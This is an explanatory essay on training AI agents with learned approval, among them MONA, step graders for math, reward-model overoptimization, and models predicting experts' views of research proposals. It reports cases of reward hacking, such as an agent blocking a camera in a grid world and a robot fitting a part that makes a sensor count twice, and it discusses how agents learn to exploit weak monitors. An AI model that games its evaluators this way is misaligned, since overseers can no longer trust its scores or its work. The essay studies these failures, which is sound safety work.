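Freezing the evaluator prevents it from learning to defer to the agent. Farquhar and colleagues did this in their programming task, where a fixed language model rated tests. But a frozen evaluator's mistakes also stay the same while the agent learns to exploit them. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Developers could keep a second evaluator that tests the agent but never rewards it. Hubinger describes a tradeoff with such checks, in which a model trained to pass a check may learn to do so without meeting the standard behind it, while an occasional check may come after the model has learned to hide its behavior.

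Fresh human ratings can correct the approval model's mistakes, especially if people rate what the agent is doing now. Suppose the dust guard appears in one of every 10,000 proposals. A random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. Once training has made the guard common, even a small sample will contain it. The new ratings help only if people can see what is wrong with it, which is the informed oversight problem again. Farquhar and colleagues add that fixing an agent after it misbehaves requires developers to design a working fix and replace the agent before it causes serious harm.

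Developers can also limit how hard the agent optimizes. In quantilization, an agent picks at random from the higher-rated actions that an ordinary, trusted policy might take, instead of always taking the highest-rated one. If that policy would fit the dust guard once in 10,000 times and the agent picks from the top 1%, it will fit the guard at most once in 100 times. An agent that always took the highest-rated action might fit it every time. The protection depends on choosing a suitable policy and percentage, and Farquhar and colleagues consider both choices difficult.

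The more common methods are to stop training early or to penalize the agent for moving too far from its original behavior. Farquhar and colleagues object that the usual measure of distance isn't directly related to how dangerous or hard to supervise an action is. It's also hard to decide how strong the penalty should be when nobody can detect the hacking it is meant to prevent.

Finally, the approval model can ask a person when it is uncertain. Christiano gives an example from his own programming, a function that chooses between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could have labeled some cases, trained a model to predict his choice, and let it decide when to use each method and when to ask him for more labels. In the trillion-action training run, asking about one action in 100,000 would produce ten million questions. Answering them at ten seconds each would take one person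 about 14 years. A team could manage that, although the hardest questions would take much longer.

This works for mistakes that the model makes with low confidence. A model trained on hundreds of approvals of ordinary dust guards may be very confident about the one that makes the sensor count double, and so wouldn't refer it to a person. Sending people a random sample of the confident decisions would help, if someone has time to investigate them properly.

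## How trained models of approval have performed

MONA had one of its clearest successes in Camera Dropbox, the grid world where the agent can block a camera, but that experiment used exact approval scores. Heath replaced them with scores from trained classifiers, which are closer to what developers of a real system would have. Research on step-by-step graders for math, reward models and the judging of research proposals adds evidence about how well a model can stand in for a person.

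### Classifiers in place of exact approval

Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled runs. Each took the time step t, the state s and the action a as input. One estimated the probability of the intended behavior, and the other estimated the probability of the hack. The approval score was the difference:

A(t,s,a) = P(intended) − P(hack)

Heath compared the best agent trained this way with the neural-network agents from the original release:

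| | Ordinary RL | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with the hack | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Episodes with the intended behavior | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it also failed to do the task in about 88% of episodes, which left it little opportunity to hack. The 1,536 steps amount to about 31 full-length episodes of 50 steps each, compared with 20,000 episodes for the original agents. Ordinary RL might not have discovered the camera trick in 31 episodes either.

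Heath trained other agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, mostly with a single run per setting. None of the agents trained with learned approval returned to frequent hacking. Heath warns that longer training could make the agents competent or bring back the hack. The classifiers may also have been too crude for the agents to learn anything from them.

Heath trained the classifiers on labels for how the sampled runs turned out, so no human judgment went into the scores. The formula gives the expected final score when an intended run earns 1, a hacked run earns −1 and any other run earns 0. The "approval" was therefore a learned critic's estimate for a corrected reward. Whoever labels the runs must already know what the hack looks like, and could have penalized it directly. Heath's experiment is useful as a test of whether MONA still works when approval is imprecise. With so little training, the agent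 mostly lost its competence.

### Human labels and rollout labels in math

Math offers a better comparison between human judgment and return estimates. When a language model solves a problem in written steps, a second model called a process reward model can score each step. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions or to reward the first model in training. The labels that teach the grader can come from two sources:

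- **People.** Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), had people mark individual steps as right or wrong, and released the labels as a dataset called PRM800K.
- **Rollouts.** *Math-Shepherd* (2024), by Wang and colleagues, avoids human labeling. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on how often it reaches the correct answer.

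If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the share of rollouts that succeed from a state estimates its value, V(s). *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point. Developers want a process reward model to judge whether the current step is correct, but rollout labels train it to estimate how likely the solution is to succeed from that step, as a value model does.

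A step's correctness and its estimated value can disagree in either direction. Suppose a step contains an arithmetic mistake, but the model that finishes the solution corrects it in three of eight attempts. The step's estimated value is 0.375. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked best to count a step as correct if any attempt succeeds, and under that rule the mistaken step passes. Now suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that each attempt has only a 10% chance of success. All eight attempts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the correct step then counts as a mistake.

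Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained graders with 7 billion parameters on labels from different sources and gave them two tests. In the first, the grader picked one of eight solutions to each problem and was scored only on whether that solution's final answer was correct. In the second, called ProcessBench, it had to find the first mistaken step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a grader can't do well by approving everything.

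| Source of the labels | Labeled solutions | Accuracy when picking one of eight | Score for finding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgment (same solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The grader trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding mistakes, despite having the least training data. Its lead was largest on competition problems, at 50.7 to 19.4 on one set and 44.3 to 19.8 on another, even though people had labeled only solutions to problems from an easier collection. On grade-school problems, the grader trained on the larger rollout dataset scored higher, 74.0 to 68.2. That fits the arithmetic above, since rollouts from a correct step rarely all fail on an easy problem. On the hardest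 set, the grader trained on that rollout dataset recognized only 54.4% of the correct solutions as correct, compared with 86.3% for the one trained on human labels.

Some of the difference may come from the solutions, because people had labeled a different collection. The two middle rows are easier to compare because they use the same problems and solutions. In those rows, judging each step directly beat rollouts by 6.4 points, though a language model did the judging rather than people.

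### Right answers from wrong steps

The order nearly reversed when the graders picked solutions. The grader trained on rollout labels did best, and the one trained on human labels scored a point lower. None of the four graders did as well as taking the most common answer among the eight, which was right 66.2% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through a mistaken step. People who checked a sample by hand found many of these, and more on harder problems. A grader that detects the mistake gives the solution a low score, so it may pass over a correct answer and do worse when only answers count. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the grader trained on human labels detected the mistake in 38.2% of cases on average. A grader built on the same base model but trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels detected it in 3.8%.

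These results support the claim that return estimates miss bad steps that lead to good scores, and that human judgment catches more of them. But a grader that finds 38% of such mistakes still misses most of them, so an agent trained on its scores would have many left to exploit.

The contest also differs from the dispute about approval in two ways. First, the recorded outcomes were reliable, unlike those from the sensor that counts one part twice, because Zhang and colleagues had the correct answer to every problem. Faulty answers would probably have made the rollout labels worse. Second, the human labels mostly record whether a step is correct, and judging that requires much less foresight than judging whether the step is promising. Someone can see that a line of algebra is valid without knowing whether it helps to solve the problem.

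Combining rollouts with a language-model judge worked better than relying on rollouts alone. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the two agreed on which step was mistaken. A grader trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Using this filter, they built a 7-billion-parameter grader that scored 73.5 on finding mistakes and picked the right answer 67.6% of the time. A 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3 and 69.3%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that they simply asked to check each step, scored 87.9 on finding mistakes. In math, then, a capable judge can replace much of the human labeling.

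Developers use rollouts mainly to avoid the cost of human step labels, which *R-PRM* (2025) describes as expensive and extremely scarce. The paper also describes rollouts as compute-intensive, biased and noisy, and treats the shortage of good step-level data as an unsolved problem.

### Step graders that behave like outcome graders

Developers who choose among approval models by their agents' results may end up selecting for outcomes. Zhang and colleagues describe something similar in step graders. In four of the openly available graders they examined, the final step, which usually contains the answer, received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Because the lowest score largely determines which solution wins, the graders were often choosing by the answer instead of the reasoning.

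The evidence shows that a model can score every step and still mostly judge the result. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers tuning their graders to pick right answers. That may be part of the cause, but at least three of the four graders also learned from labels derived from final answers, which could produce the same pattern without any later tuning. The evidence doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from the developers' tuning.

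The best way to combine step scores depends on the labels. With human labels, multiplying the scores of all the steps works well, since each score is roughly the chance that one step is correct. With rollout labels, it works better to use only the last step's score. Suppose a solution has an even chance of reaching a correct answer after each of its first three steps, and reaches one at the fourth. A value model might score the steps 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying these gives 0.125, a low score for a correct solution, because it counts the same uncertainty about the future three times.

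### Searching against a learned score

Choosing among eight solutions gives few chances to exploit a grader's errors, but an agent in training can try millions of actions and learn from every error that raises its score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimizing against a learned reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy while tracking both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose to a peak and then fell. Heath cites this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

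When the optimizer samples n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest, a simple formula fits the true improvement:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behavior. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the improvement is gone. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the score rises by 2.5 at d = 5 and is back where it started at d = 10. For reinforcement learning the fitted formula is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more training data allowed more optimization before the true score started to fall.

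This is a problem for approval models because developers see only the proxy's score, so they can't tell when the peak has passed. Cutting off later rewards wouldn't help, because each complete answer in the experiment received only one rating. Better oversight can move the peak, at least on math problems, where the challenger moved it in the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

The exact curve may not carry over to human raters. In the 2022 experiment, the proxies and the judge they imitated were models of the same general kind, so they may have disagreed in different ways than a model and a person would. The experiment also didn't account for human error, because it treated the judge's score as the truth.

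### Mistaking approval for reward

People often find it easier to compare two examples of behavior than to rate one. Developers fit a function to these comparisons that assigns a score to each step, so that the preferred example usually has the higher total. They typically treat this function as a reward and train the agent to maximize its sum.

Knox and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024), question that interpretation. It assumes that people add up the rewards they see in each example. People may instead prefer the example that departs less from the best available behavior. A chess coach might prefer a quiet move that sets up a win to the capture of a pawn that loses the game, although only the capture brings an immediate gain. In that case the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage:

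A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s)

An action's advantage is Q\* − V\*, the action value minus the state value under optimal play. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. An advantage already takes the future into account, so it works like approval. Developers who use it as a reward in ordinary RL count the future twice.

With exact advantages, this does no harm. An agent that always takes the best action collects a total of 0, and any other agent collects less, so the best policy stays the same. But comparisons can't determine the function's zero point. If people compare examples of equal length, adding 0.2 to every step's score leaves the comparisons unchanged.

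Suppose the robot can either drop the part into the bin, which ends the task and has a true advantage of 0, or wipe the bin first, which wastes a little time and has an advantage of −0.1. After the shift, the learned scores are 0.2 and 0.1:

- A robot that takes the action with the highest score drops the part, as it should.
- A robot that maximizes the sum of the scores can wipe the bin 100 times and then drop the part, for a total of 10.2.

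The second robot still misbehaves even though every comparison that trained the function was correct. Knox and colleagues found that mistaking advantages for rewards is not especially harmful if designers deal with one specific pitfall. They still recommend taking the action with the highest advantage, which is simpler and works better. This gives developers a reason to use learned approval one step at a time even if they aren't worried about reward hacking.

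Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to fine-tuning language models. Developers usually treat a whole answer as one action, so they use the score more or less correctly even if it is really an advantage. The argument depends on how people form preferences. The advantage interpretation is plausible because human trainers were earlier found to consider the future when giving feedback, but raters may also mix judgments of advantage and reward or switch between them.

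### Predicting which research experts prefer

A strong model can often tell whether a step in a math solution is right. A research plan may be impossible to check for years, so an approval model would have to reproduce expert judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' preferences are a form of approval given in advance.

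Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about matched those of people from the other pair 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only proposals that the confident researcher had scored at least two points apart and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

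They estimate human accuracy on these pairs at 77%. For each proposal, they drew a score from a researcher who hadn't discussed it with the person who supplied the label, then checked which proposal in the pair scored higher. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and comparing those two scores directly gave 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time with the most reasoning and 48% with little. The other models' scores were within the range that guessing could produce. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance.

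Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. This suggests that a generally capable model isn't necessarily good at predicting these preferences. The small number of pairs makes it hard to rank the models, though.

Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions for the human raters warned against this. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on 18 pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points. Fable 5 was much more accurate, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

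Examples of the researchers' earlier judgments helped only some models. The models' explanations showed that they often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked. An approval model that learns this shortcut can predict many ratings correctly without assessing the plan, and an agent could raise its ratings by mentioning techniques the researcher likes.

The human results in this test are also a reason for caution about approval. The 77% applies to pairs on which someone had a strong and confident preference after a discussion. If developers instead collected quick individual ratings of research proposals, most of what an approval model learned could be noise. Careful ratings are slow to collect. On the schedule Baig and colleagues describe, each researcher spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on every five questions. With four researchers per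 question, this comes to about 90 hours of expert time for 92 usable comparisons.

Models seem to have similar trouble when they propose research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind in their choice of concrete approaches. Published work is an imperfect standard, since a good idea may go unpublished if nobody has the time or money to pursue it.

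Models do much better when they can learn from results as they go. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, and a fixed coding agent ran them and reported back. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best recruited human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

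The two tests measure different skills. *TasteVal* gave models a fixed problem and let them correct their course after each experiment, while *TASTE* required them to predict people's opinions of work that nobody had started. Even so, models guided by outcomes already design better experiments than experts do, at least on problems with a clear score, but models that try to predict expert approval of a research proposal do little better than chance. Developers who want far-sighted approval for research would therefore still need experts to judge many of the proposals, and would have to give up some of the progress that feedback from results makes possible.
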